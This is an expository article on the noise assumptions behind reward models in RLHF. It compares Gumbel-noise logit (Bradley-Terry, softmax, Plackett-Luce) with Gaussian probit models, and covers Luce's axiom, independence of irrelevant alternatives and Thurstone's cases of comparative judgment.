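# Logit and Probit Choice Models in Reward Learning: What the Gumbel and Gaussian Noise Assumptions Change

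## Random utility models and how reward models use them

A random utility model is a mathematical description of how people choose. It gives each option a utility, a number that is partly random, and assumes that the chooser takes the option with the highest utility. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, applied the idea to judgements such as which of two cylinders is heavier or which of two handwriting samples is better. Economists took it up from 1960 onwards. In *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Koyejo mentions an early success, Daniel McFadden's forecast of demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid-transit railway before it was built.

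Developers now use the same models to train chatbots. They ask people to choose between responses and use the choices to fit a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that gives each response to a prompt a score. "Reward" is the machine-learning word for what economists call utility. People disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so a developer who wants a single score per response has to assume something about the noise, the random part of utility. The usual assumption is that the noise is independent across responses and has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. This gives the logit model, which is called the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options. The main alternative is Gaussian noise, which has a symmetrical bell curve and may be correlated between responses. This gives the probit model.

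### Utility, noise and choice

For response $i$, write

$$U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

The reward $r_i$ is a fixed number, and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the chooser's valuation $U_i$ of response $i$ on that occasion. The chooser picks the response with the largest $U_i$.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the sea has tides. Response A is a clear paragraph with reward 1, and response B is a rambling one with reward 0. An annotator (a person whom the developer pays to compare responses) compares them. With noise of −0.3 for A and +0.4 for B, the utilities are 0.7 and 0.4, so the annotator picks A. On another occasion, the same annotator compares them again and the rewards are unchanged, but the noise is −0.8 for A and +0.5 for B. The utilities are now 0.2 and 0.5, so the annotator picks B.

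In general A wins whenever $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $r_A - r_B$. The probability of preferring A is therefore

$$P(A \succ B) = F(r_A - r_B),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$. This $F$ is the link function, the curve that turns a reward difference into a probability of preference. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, require it to increase and to satisfy $F(t) = 1 - F(-t)$, so that equal rewards mean an even split. One curve can serve for every pair only if the noise difference has the same distribution for every pair. If annotators are more erratic about some responses than about others, each pair needs a curve of its own.

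When two responses are compared and the difference between their noise terms is distributed symmetrically around zero, the majority prefers the response with the higher reward. The noise distribution determines how large that majority is for a given reward difference. Predicting preference percentages from rewards, or inferring rewards from percentages, therefore requires specifying a noise distribution.

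Hess, Daly and Batley (2018) point out in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* that consistency with a random utility model means only that people behave as if they were maximising utility, whatever mental process they use. Applying such a model to annotators therefore doesn't require assuming that they have utilities in their minds.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

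Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use these scores. The basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Annotators compare pairs of its responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer at the end that outputs one number instead of text.

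Fitting means maximum likelihood: the developer searches for the rewards under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Let $y^+$ be the response that the annotator chose for prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the one that the annotator rejected. If $F$ is the logistic function $\sigma$, as it is under independent Gumbel noise, the penalty for each comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

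The loss is about 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 when the order is reversed. If 100 annotators compared the same two responses and 73 chose A, the best-fitting gap would put A about 1 point ahead, because $\sigma(1)$ is roughly 0.73. Real datasets have far fewer labels per comparison and cover only a sparse sample of the possible comparisons, so the network has to extrapolate to responses that no annotator saw.

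The last step concerns the policy, which is the language model regarded as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training pushes the policy $\pi$ towards high reward and penalises it for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

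where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions lie apart, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker leash. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)} .$$

The size of a reward gap therefore matters, not just its sign. A gap of 1 point multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 148 when $\beta$ is 5. Halpern and colleagues conclude that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. A wrong noise assumption can cause such errors. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) explains how direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for $\pi^\star$ to express rewards through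 the policy's own probabilities, then fits the policy directly with the same Bradley-Terry likelihood.

### No natural zero and no natural unit

In the earlier example, the annotator's utility was 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B. The annotator would still choose A if we added 5 to both utilities, giving 5.7 and 5.4, or multiplied both by 10, giving 7 and 4. Adding a constant to all utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no choice, so no amount of choice data can determine the constant or the multiplier.

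Adding the same value to every option's utility leaves the distribution of choices unchanged even if that value is random, as Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. Thurstone gave the example of an observer in a generous mood who sees more excellence than usual in both samples of handwriting. If the mood raises both by exactly the same amount, the comparison doesn't change. Noise therefore affects choices only through how it differs between responses.

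Rescaling the rewards leaves the choice probabilities unchanged only if the noise is multiplied by the same factor. If the rewards double but the noise stays the same, the gap between A and B grows from 1 to 2, and under the logistic curve the share of annotators who prefer A rises from 73 to 88 per cent. That is a different prediction, which data can refute. Choices determine only the size of a reward gap relative to the size of the noise, so modellers pick a zero and a unit by convention. Thurstone used the scale value of one specimen as his zero and the spread of judgements about it as his unit. Users of the logit model fix the noise at the standard Gumbel distribution, so every reward is measured in units of that noise.

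A score of 3 from a reward model therefore means nothing on its own. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant may also differ between prompts, so a poem and an answer to a tax question that both score 3 need not be equally good. This doesn't affect the policy in the formula above, where a constant for the whole prompt cancels. An overall change of scale also matters little, because doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, which the developer sets anyway.

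A single $\beta$ cannot correct for noise that is larger on some prompts than on others. Where the scale of the annotators' noise is twice as large, the same true difference in quality produces half the learned reward gap.

### Fickle judges or differing tastes

In the equation $U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, the noise term $\varepsilon_i$ can represent either inconsistency within one person or lasting differences between people. In the first case, an annotator comparing the same two responses might prefer one on Monday and the other on Thursday. In the second, each annotator has a settled opinion, but opinions differ between annotators, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question.

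Thurstone distinguished between a single observer who judges each pair many times (Case I) and a group in which everyone judges each pair once (Case II). He thought it reasonable to extend the model to a group as long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. In economics, as Hess and colleagues recount, Block and Marschak had in mind one person repeating a task, while McFadden reinterpreted the model as describing a population with varying tastes. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) showed that both interpretations give the same choice probabilities. A person who draws a new utility function for every choice produces the same probabilities as an experimenter who draws people at random from a population with fixed but differing utility functions and offers each a single choice. Utility functions can also vary both within and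 between people.

The equivalence holds only when each annotator makes a single choice. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, and someone who has just picked A chooses again. If the noise is fresh inconsistency, the chance of A is still 70 per cent; if it is settled taste, the chance is 100 per cent. A dataset with one judgement per annotator cannot distinguish the two cases. Standard RLHF in effect assumes inconsistency, since, as Halpern and colleagues put it, the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. That assumption is plausible for arithmetic but plainly not for questions about abortion or table manners, where the fitted reward is a compromise between people with different settled views.

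Taste also makes it hard to believe that the noise is independent across responses. Tastes attach to qualities, and responses share qualities. An annotator who likes brevity more than most will place every short answer above its average utility, all together. In symbols, let $z_i$ be the brevity of response $i$ and $a_n$ the amount by which annotator $n$'s liking for brevity departs from the average. The noise is then

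$$\varepsilon_{ni} = a_n z_i + e_{ni},$$

where $e_{ni}$ is whatever idiosyncratic remainder is left. Two responses with similar $z$ have nearly the same first term, so their noise rises and falls together.

McFadden illustrates the consequence of independent noise with a choice between a pony and a bicycle. Suppose people split evenly between the two, and then a second bicycle becomes available that differs from the first only in colour and trim. Those who wanted the pony still want it, and the rest divide evenly between the bicycles, so the shares are one half, one quarter and one quarter. A model with independent noise of equal size instead predicts a third for each option, because all three have the same reward and interchangeable noise. It therefore wrongly predicts that the pony loses a third of its supporters. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, so independent Gaussian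 noise of equal size leads to the same error as independent Gumbel noise.

Independent noise can reproduce the split among these three options if the pony's noise is much larger than the bicycles'. Subtracting the taste that the two bicycles share from all three utilities changes no choice and leaves nearly all the noise on the pony. This approach fails when a second pony is added. The choice between the two bicycles then needs little noise because they hardly differ, and so does the choice between the two ponies, but the choice between a pony and a bicycle needs a lot. Only correlated noise can meet all three requirements.

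Language models routinely produce this situation. Halpern and colleagues observe that sampled responses cluster around a few underlying answers, each paraphrased in many ways. Thurstone judged it safe to set the correlation to zero for complex material such as handwriting. But he was considering two influences on a judge at the moment of comparison, a generous mood that makes both specimens seem better and a contrast effect that makes them seem more different. His argument gives little reason to ignore correlation that comes from a lasting taste both responses satisfy.

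### Three assumptions about the noise

A noise model therefore combines three separate assumptions: the shape of the distribution, whether its spread is the same for all responses, and whether the noise is independent across them. Modellers can change one and keep the others. Thurstone kept the Gaussian shape and simplified the other two in stages. His Case III sets the correlation to zero but lets each specimen have its own spread. His Case V also makes the spreads equal, which he recommended only for "rather coarse scaling". *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) contrasts the usual reward model, in which every response has noise from the same standard Gumbel distribution, with a Gaussian one in which each response has its own standard deviation. Correlated Gaussian noise, the most general of the three kinds in the table, requires a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which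 contains the variance of each utility and the covariance of each pair.

| Noise | Shape | Equal size for all responses? | Independent across responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gumbel (logit) | Gumbel | Yes | Yes |
| Independent Gaussian (independent probit) | Normal | Optional: equal in Thurstone's Case V, unequal in his Case III | Yes |
| Correlated Gaussian (correlated probit) | Normal | Optional | No |

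The first and last rows differ in the noise's shape and independence, and usually in whether its size is equal across options. So if a correlated probit model predicts people's choices better than a logit model does, that result alone is not evidence about the effect of the noise's shape. The pony example gives reason to suspect the correlation first. Isolating the effect of shape requires comparing independent Gumbel noise with independent Gaussian noise of equal size.

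## Independent Gumbel noise and the logit model

The logit model assumes that each response's noise is a separate draw from one Gumbel distribution. In the standard form, the probability that a draw falls at or below $x$ is

$$G(x) = e^{-e^{-x}} .$$

The density peaks at 0, but the long upper tail pulls the mean up to about 0.58. The standard deviation is about 1.28. About 5 per cent of draws exceed 3, while only about two in a billion fall below −3. The distribution has several names. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) uses "largest extreme value type I", older psychology papers use "double exponential", and the lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) use "Weibull", which usually refers to a related distribution.

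"Extreme value" refers to the largest of many independent draws. If subtracting a suitable constant is enough to make this maximum converge to a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution has the Gumbel shape. There is no obvious reason to think an annotator's opinion of a response is such a maximum, but Gumbel noise is attractive because it simplifies the algebra.

### From Gumbel noise to the softmax

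Take $K$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, and suppose for the moment that response $i$ has utility exactly $u$. A rival $j$ falls below $u$ if its noise is less than $u - r_j$, which has probability

$$e^{-e^{-(u-r_j)}} = \exp\!\big(-e^{r_j} e^{-u}\big).$$

Because the noise is independent, the probability that every rival falls below $u$ is the product of these terms. The density of $U_i$ at $u$ is $e^{r_i}e^{-u}\exp(-e^{r_i}e^{-u})$. Multiplying the two and integrating over all values of $u$ gives

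$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{r_i} e^{-u} \exp\!\big(-S e^{-u}\big)\, du, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}.$$

The substitution $t = e^{-u}$ turns this into $e^{r_i}\int_0^\infty e^{-St}\,dt$, and so

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_j}} .$$

This formula is the softmax. The derivation uses all three assumptions about the noise. Independence lets us multiply the probabilities. The Gumbel shape puts each competing response's reward in an exponent, so multiplying the probabilities adds the terms $e^{r_j}$. Equal scale gives every exponent the same factor $e^{-u}$; if one response's noise had twice the scale, its exponent would contain $e^{-u/2}$ and the sum would no longer factor.

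*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a shorter proof and credits the result to Holman and Marley. If $\varepsilon$ is standard Gumbel noise, then $e^{-\varepsilon}$ is an exponential waiting time with mean 1. Picking the largest $r_i + \varepsilon_i$ is the same as picking the smallest $e^{-\varepsilon_i}/e^{r_i}$. This is like giving each response an alarm clock that rings at random, at an average rate of $e^{r_i}$ per hour, and choosing the response whose clock rings first. Each response's chance of being chosen is proportional to its clock's rate, $e^{r_i}$.

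The earlier example had two answers about tides, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. If we add a third answer C, accurate but incomplete, with reward 0.5, the rates are 2.72 for A, 1.65 for C and 1 for B. They sum to 5.37, so the model predicts that 50.6 per cent of annotators pick A, 30.7 per cent C and 18.6 per cent B.

*Conditional Logit Models* extends the model from two options to many using another property of the Gumbel distribution. The largest of several utilities with Gumbel noise is itself a reward plus Gumbel noise, where the reward is $\log \sum_j e^{r_j}$ over the group. A is therefore chosen over both B and C with the same probability as over a single response with reward 0.97. A group of $k$ responses that share the reward $r$ acts like one response with reward $r + \log k$, and the added $\log k$ will matter when the responses are near-copies of each other.

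### Two responses and the Bradley-Terry loss

With two responses the softmax reduces to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

The difference between two independent standard Gumbel draws therefore has the logistic distribution. The link function is symmetric even though Gumbel noise is skewed, because each draw is equally likely to be the larger.

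The Bradley-Terry loss is the sum of the penalties $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$ over all comparisons in the dataset. The slope of each penalty determines how strongly training widens the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Its magnitude equals the probability that the current reward model assigns to the opposite choice. This probability is 0.27 if the chosen response leads by 1 point, 0.73 if it trails by 1 point, and below 0.01 if it leads by 5, so comparisons that the model gets confidently right hardly change it.

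The same method works for larger choice sets. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) define the loss for a message $y$ chosen from a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of any size as the negative logarithm of its softmax probability. For a set of two, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

Some annotators rank several responses instead of naming a favourite. If they rank by utility, the alarm clocks give the probability at once. An exponential clock has no memory, so after the first one rings the remaining clocks are in a fresh race among themselves. The probability of a complete ranking is then a chain of softmax choices, each from the responses still left:

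$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{l=k}^{K} e^{r(y_l)}} .$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model, which *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) traces to Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975. The loss for one ranking is the negative logarithm of the product. In the example, the ranking A, C, B has probability 0.506 × 0.622, or about 0.32.

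Splitting that ranking into three pairwise comparisons and multiplying their probabilities gives 0.28 instead. This calculation assumes that the annotator draws new noise for each comparison, so about a fifth of the probability goes to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which can't occur in a ranking.

### Luce's axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959, in *Individual Choice Behavior*, without assuming any noise at all. He started from a condition on the choice probabilities themselves. Write $P_S(x)$ for the probability of choosing $x$ from the set $S$. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that, for any two options $x$ and $y$ and any two sets $S$ and $T$ that contain both,

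$$\frac{P_S(x)}{P_S(y)} = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_T(y)} .$$

The softmax satisfies this because the probabilities of $x$ and $y$ have the same denominator, so their ratio is $e^{r_x - r_y}$ regardless of the other options. In the example, A is chosen 2.72 times as often as B both when they are the only options (73 to 27 per cent) and when C is added (50.6 to 18.6 per cent).

Luce also proved the converse. If the probabilities obey the axiom and none of them is 0 or 1, there are positive numbers $v_1, \dots, v_n$ for which $P_S(i) = v_i / \sum_{j \in S} v_j$ in every set $S$. These numbers are unique up to a common multiplier, which becomes an arbitrary additive constant in the rewards $r_i = \log v_i$. Under these conditions, IIA is therefore equivalent to the softmax.

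That assumption does not determine how the rewards depend on the options' features. In *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit*, Breitmoser (2020) considers options with several measurable attributes and needs three invariance conditions in addition to IIA to derive the form McFadden used.

Pairwise data cannot test the axiom directly, because a test requires changing which other options are available. But the axiom does imply that odds multiply across pairs. If annotators prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent of the time.

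### Why pairs cannot single out Gumbel noise

Gumbel noise produces the softmax. For some years, researchers did not know whether other noise distributions could also produce it. The answer depends on how many options people choose from.

Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that a model whose noise is independent and identically distributed across responses obeys Luce's axiom for pairs if and only if the difference between two noise terms is logistic. Yellott shows that the noise terms themselves need not be Gumbel. For example, flipping the Gumbel distribution so that its long tail points downwards changes the sign of the difference between two draws, but the logistic distribution is symmetrical, so every pairwise probability stays the same. In 1964, Laha constructed another distribution with logistic differences that is neither Gumbel nor its mirror image. Its formula takes up at least a page,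 and Yellott remarks that nobody would want to base a theory of choice on it.

Best-of-three choices do separate the Gumbel distribution from its mirror image. The table gives both models the rewards of the tide example.

| Choice | Gumbel noise | Mirror-image Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| A over C | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| C over B | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| A from all three | 50.6% | 54.0% |
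| C from all three | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| B from all three | 18.6% | 15.3% |

The gap is small. Even with the rewards known, it takes more than 800 choices to reduce the 95 per cent margin of error on A's share to 3.4 points. No amount of pairwise data would reveal the gap.

The general reason lies in the characteristic function of the noise, $\varphi(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{it\varepsilon}]$, which encodes the whole distribution as a complex number for each $t$. For the difference between two independent draws, the characteristic function is $\varphi(t)\varphi(-t) = |\varphi(t)|^2$. Pairs reveal the size of $\varphi$ but lose its angle, and distributions that differ only in the angle look the same. A choice among three depends on two noise differences at once, and their joint characteristic function is

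$$\varphi(s)\,\varphi(t)\,\varphi(-s-t).$$

The angles no longer cancel, and they determine the angle of $\varphi$ up to a term proportional to $t$. That term corresponds to adding the same constant to all the noise, which changes no choice. This argument requires dividing by $\varphi$, so it can fail where $\varphi$ is zero, but the Gumbel distribution's characteristic function is never zero.

McFadden had proved a uniqueness theorem in 1974. According to Yellott, who had found a similar proof independently in 1971, McFadden's version covered choice sets of every size and needed an extra technical condition, which holds for instance when $\varphi$ never vanishes. Yellott's 1977 theorem drops the extra condition and needs much less data: a model with independent, identically distributed noise matches Luce's axiom for pairs and triples if and only if the noise is Gumbel, apart from shifts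 and changes of scale. His remaining requirement is that the noise difference has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function over the whole line, so that noise confined to a finite interval is out. (Such noise could not satisfy the axiom anyway.)

He also conjectured that three options would identify every noise distribution in this way, but Yellott later disproved this by constructing two different distributions that give the same probabilities for all choices among three objects. The theorem about Gumbel noise still holds, because its proof relies only on the Gumbel distribution's own characteristic function.

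Gaussian noise is an exception to the rule about pairs. Cramér proved that if the difference between two independent draws is normal, then each draw is normal. So if the noise is independent and identically distributed and the pairwise link function is exactly the normal CDF, the noise must be Gaussian. The Gumbel theorem also depends on the noise being independent, because adding the same random amount to every utility leaves all choices unchanged but makes the noise correlated and no longer Gumbel.

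These theorems are also about everything two models could predict across all possible rewards, so a finite dataset that fits the softmax is weaker evidence. Even perfect agreement with Luce's axiom wouldn't show that Gumbel noise produces people's choices, because the axiom yields the same predictions without any noise. Yellott calls the noise mechanism "redundant excess baggage" for someone who already accepts the axiom.

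He offers a more intuitive argument for the Gumbel distribution. Suppose someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses from a tray with $k$ identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. If each serving has its own independent noise, coffee's best utility on the full tray is its reward plus the largest of $k$ draws. The probabilities stay the same for every $k$ and all rewards only if taking the largest of $k$ draws shifts the noise distribution without changing its shape, and only Gumbel noise has this property. The shift is $\log k$ for every drink, so it doesn't affect the choice probabilities.

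Picking the response with the lowest utility is the same as picking the highest after reversing every sign, which turns the Gumbel noise into its mirror image. Because the Gumbel distribution is lopsided, its mirror image has a different shape, and choices of the worst response among three violate IIA if choices of the best satisfy it. In the tide example, annotators would reject B rather than A by 2.7 to 1 when only those two are on offer, and by 3.5 to 1 when C is there too. Luce proved in 1959 that no noise distribution lets both kinds of choice satisfy IIA unless all options are equally likely. Both can satisfy it if annotators reverse only the rewards when looking for the worst response and leave the noise as it is, but the noise is then harder to interpret as part of what they think of a response.

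### The red bus and the blue bus

The logit model works for the tray of drinks because every option is duplicated the same number of times. It fails when only one option is duplicated, as with the pony and the two bicycles. In the best-known version of that example, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that runs at the same times and is just as good. The shares should become 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, but the logit model predicts 1/3 each. With nine such buses, it would predict a share of only 1/10 for the car.

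When the blue bus is added, the odds of choosing the car over the red bus should rise from 1:1 to 2:1, but IIA keeps them at 1:1. The model draws noise separately for each bus, so the two buses together gain a bonus of $\log 2$ that is appropriate for two independent options.

*The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) reverses the example by removing a bus instead of adding one. With all three vehicles in service, the true shares are 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. A logit model fits these perfectly with a reward of $\log 2$ for the car and 0 for each bus. When the blue bus breaks down, the model predicts 2/3 for the car and 1/3 for the red bus, as if two thirds of the blue bus's passengers would rather drive than board a red one. A logit model can therefore fit choices from one set of options perfectly and still predict badly when an option is removed.

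*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) credits the red bus/blue bus example to the economist Gérard Debreu, but his 1960 review of Luce's book used musical recordings, in a passage quoted by Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019) in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*. A listener chooses a recording of the Debussy quartet with probability 3/5 over either of two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony, which have the same orchestra but different conductors. The listener is indifferent between the two conductors. These pairwise odds imply values of 3, 2 and 2, so Luce's axiom gives Debussy a probability of 3/7 when all three recordings are available. The listener would then choose a Beethoven recording with probability 4/7, despite preferring Debussy to either one alone. Kruis and colleagues instead expect probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and report that comparable experiments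 have since confirmed this.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem for text with three messages that guess someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" to the menu should not reduce the votes for "dog", but in a logit model it does. They argue that preferences over text violate IIA in general, because almost any message has others that are nearly equivalent to it. The damage to fitted reward models is serious when annotators choose from longer lists, but not pronounced in standard RLHF, where they compare pairs.

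### Why modellers use it all the same

Economists knew about this defect early and kept using the model. In the abstract of *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) called IIA quite unrealistic in many situations but also called logit "extremely attractive because of its computational simplicity". A softmax over $K$ responses takes $K$ exponentials and a sum, while most other noise distributions leave an integral with no closed form.

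Fitting is easy as well. The log-probability of a choice is $r_i - \log\sum_j e^{r_j}$, and its derivative with respect to $r_k$ is 1 or 0, according to whether the annotator chose $k$, minus the predicted probability $p_k$. Now move all the rewards at once in some direction $a = (a_1, \dots, a_K)$. The second derivative of the log-probability along that direction is

$$-\Big(\sum_k p_k a_k^2 - \big(\sum_k p_k a_k\big)^2\Big),$$

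which is minus the variance of $a_k$ when $k$ is drawn with probability $p_k$. A variance is never negative, so the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards: any peak that an algorithm finds is the highest there is. The surface is flat only where the data leave rewards undetermined, as with the arbitrary constant. A peak may fail to exist, though. If A wins all ten of its comparisons with B and nothing else constrains the two, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between them grows, and the developer has to penalise large rewards or stop early.

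If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights as well as in the rewards, so any local maximum is global. Economists with linear utilities have this guarantee, but developers of modern reward models don't, because the log-likelihood can have local peaks in the weights of a neural network under any noise model. The logit assumption still gives these developers a well-behaved loss that takes little compute.

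The logit model also needs fewer parameters than a model with correlated noise. It has one reward per response, with one of them fixed by convention, while correlated noise adds parameters for pairs of responses. Within one fixed set of options, the logit model can still fit any non-zero shares exactly if each reward is the logarithm of the option's share, as with the shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for the car and the two buses. McFadden notes that one can use a logit model in empirical work without any theory of choice behind it, and adds "misused" in brackets. This use is harmless if the model only summarizes choices from a single set of options.

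IIA makes the logit model useful but also causes its failures. Because the axiom links choice probabilities across all menus, a developer can collect only pairwise comparisons and still predict which of ten responses people would like best. The developer can also predict how a response that no annotator has seen would fare against the rest, once the reward model has scored it. Wise and Hausman instead gave up that convenience and let Gaussian noise be correlated between options.

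## Gaussian noise, correlation and the probit model

Thurstone's model of 1927 had Gaussian noise, and in its full form the noise could be correlated. Each specimen has a scale value $S$, which corresponds to the reward, and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for its noise, which he called its discriminal dispersion. The noise terms of two specimens in the same comparison have correlation $\rho$. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, a companion paper, he wrote the law as

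$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The equation turns percentages into distances between specimens. Here $x_{12}$ is the observed share of judgements in favour of specimen 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, and 76 per cent gives about 0.71.

### Thurstone's five cases

A set of $n$ specimens gives $n(n-1)/2$ equations, one for each pair. If every pair had its own correlation, there would be as many unknown correlations as equations, leaving none to determine the scale values. Thurstone therefore assumed one correlation for the whole series, even in Case I, the most general of his five cases. Case II applies the same equation to a group of judges.

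| Case | Assumption about the noise | Standard deviation of the difference | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | One correlation for all pairs | $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$ | $2n-1$ |
| III | No correlation | $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$ | $2n-2$ |
| IV | No correlation, similar dispersions | about $0.707(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$ | $2n-2$ |
| V | No correlation, equal dispersions | $1.414\,\sigma$ | $n-1$ |

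In Case I, five specimens give ten equations for nine unknowns, and Thurstone took five as the minimum for a solution. Case IV makes the equations linear, so they are easier to solve by hand. For dispersions of 1 and 1.5, its formula gives 1.77 for the dispersion of the difference, compared with the exact value of 1.80. In Case V, two specimens are one dispersion apart if 76 per cent of judgments favour one over the other.

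Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. If all five specimens are equally good, every share is one half and $x_{12}$ is 0 for every pair, so any dispersions and correlation fit the data. If the dispersions are equal, the square root becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ for every pair, and raising the correlation has the same effect as shrinking the unit of measurement. When all responses have equally noisy utilities, correlation therefore affects choices only if some pairs are more correlated than others, which Thurstone had to rule out.

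For a single observer, Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing that makes the noise normal, so he didn't claim to have discovered that it is normal. Stretching the scale can always make the noise normal for one specimen, but whether the same stretch works for the others is an empirical question. Thurstone proposed checking whether the Gaussian shape fitted better than rectangular or triangular ones, and thought that experimental data would easily show the rectangular shape to be badly wrong.

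### The probability for a pair

The modern version gives the utilities of all $n$ responses a joint Gaussian distribution with means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The mean $\mu_i$ is the reward of response $i$. The difference between two jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so $U_i - U_j$ has mean $\mu_i - \mu_j$ and variance

$$\sigma_{ij}^2 = \Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}.$$

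Response $i$ wins when this difference is positive. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's law solved for the share, with $\Sigma_{ij} = \rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$. It is the probit model for two options. For larger sets, the model is usually called "multinomial probit", a name Benavoli and Azzimonti use specifically for correlated noise.

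Suppose the two answers about tides have rewards of 1 and 0, and each has noise of unit variance. With independent noise, $\sigma_{ij}$ is $\sqrt2$, and 76 per cent of annotators prefer the better answer. A correlation of 0.5 between the noise terms raises the share to 84 per cent, a correlation of 0.9 raises it to 99 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 72 per cent. Under the logit model, the reward gap alone would determine the share.

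This dependence on correlation is plausible for text. If two copies of an answer differ only by a spelling mistake, the difference in quality is small, but most annotators will choose the clean copy because nearly everything they might disagree about is the same in both. In the formula, a gap of 0.1 with a correlation of 0.99 gives the same 76 per cent as a gap of 1 with independent noise. A logit model fitted to these choices would have to treat the spelling mistake as a large loss of quality.

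### Changing only the shape

To isolate the effect of the shape, take three options with mean utilities 1, 0 and 0 and independent Gaussian noise of unit variance. The first option beats either of the others 76.0 per cent of the time. Its probability of being the best of the three is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi'(u-1)\,\Phi(u)^2\,du \approx 0.634,$$

where $\Phi'$ is the normal density. A logit model that also gives 76.0 per cent for the pairs needs a reward gap of 1.154, and its softmax puts the first option's share of the three-way choice at 61.3 per cent. The two models differ by about 2 points, and an experimenter would need more than 2,000 three-way choices to bring the 95 per cent margin of error down to that size.

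The difference grows with the number of options. With nine rivals of mean 0 instead of two, the first option's choice probability is 34.1 per cent in the Gaussian model and 26.1 per cent in the logit model. The odds between the first option and any one rival stay at 3.2 to 1 in the logit model, as IIA requires. In the Gaussian model they are 3.2 to 1 with two options, 3.5 to 1 with three and 4.7 to 1 with ten. Independent Gaussian noise therefore violates IIA too, though here the violation favours the strongest option and does not depend on similarity between options.

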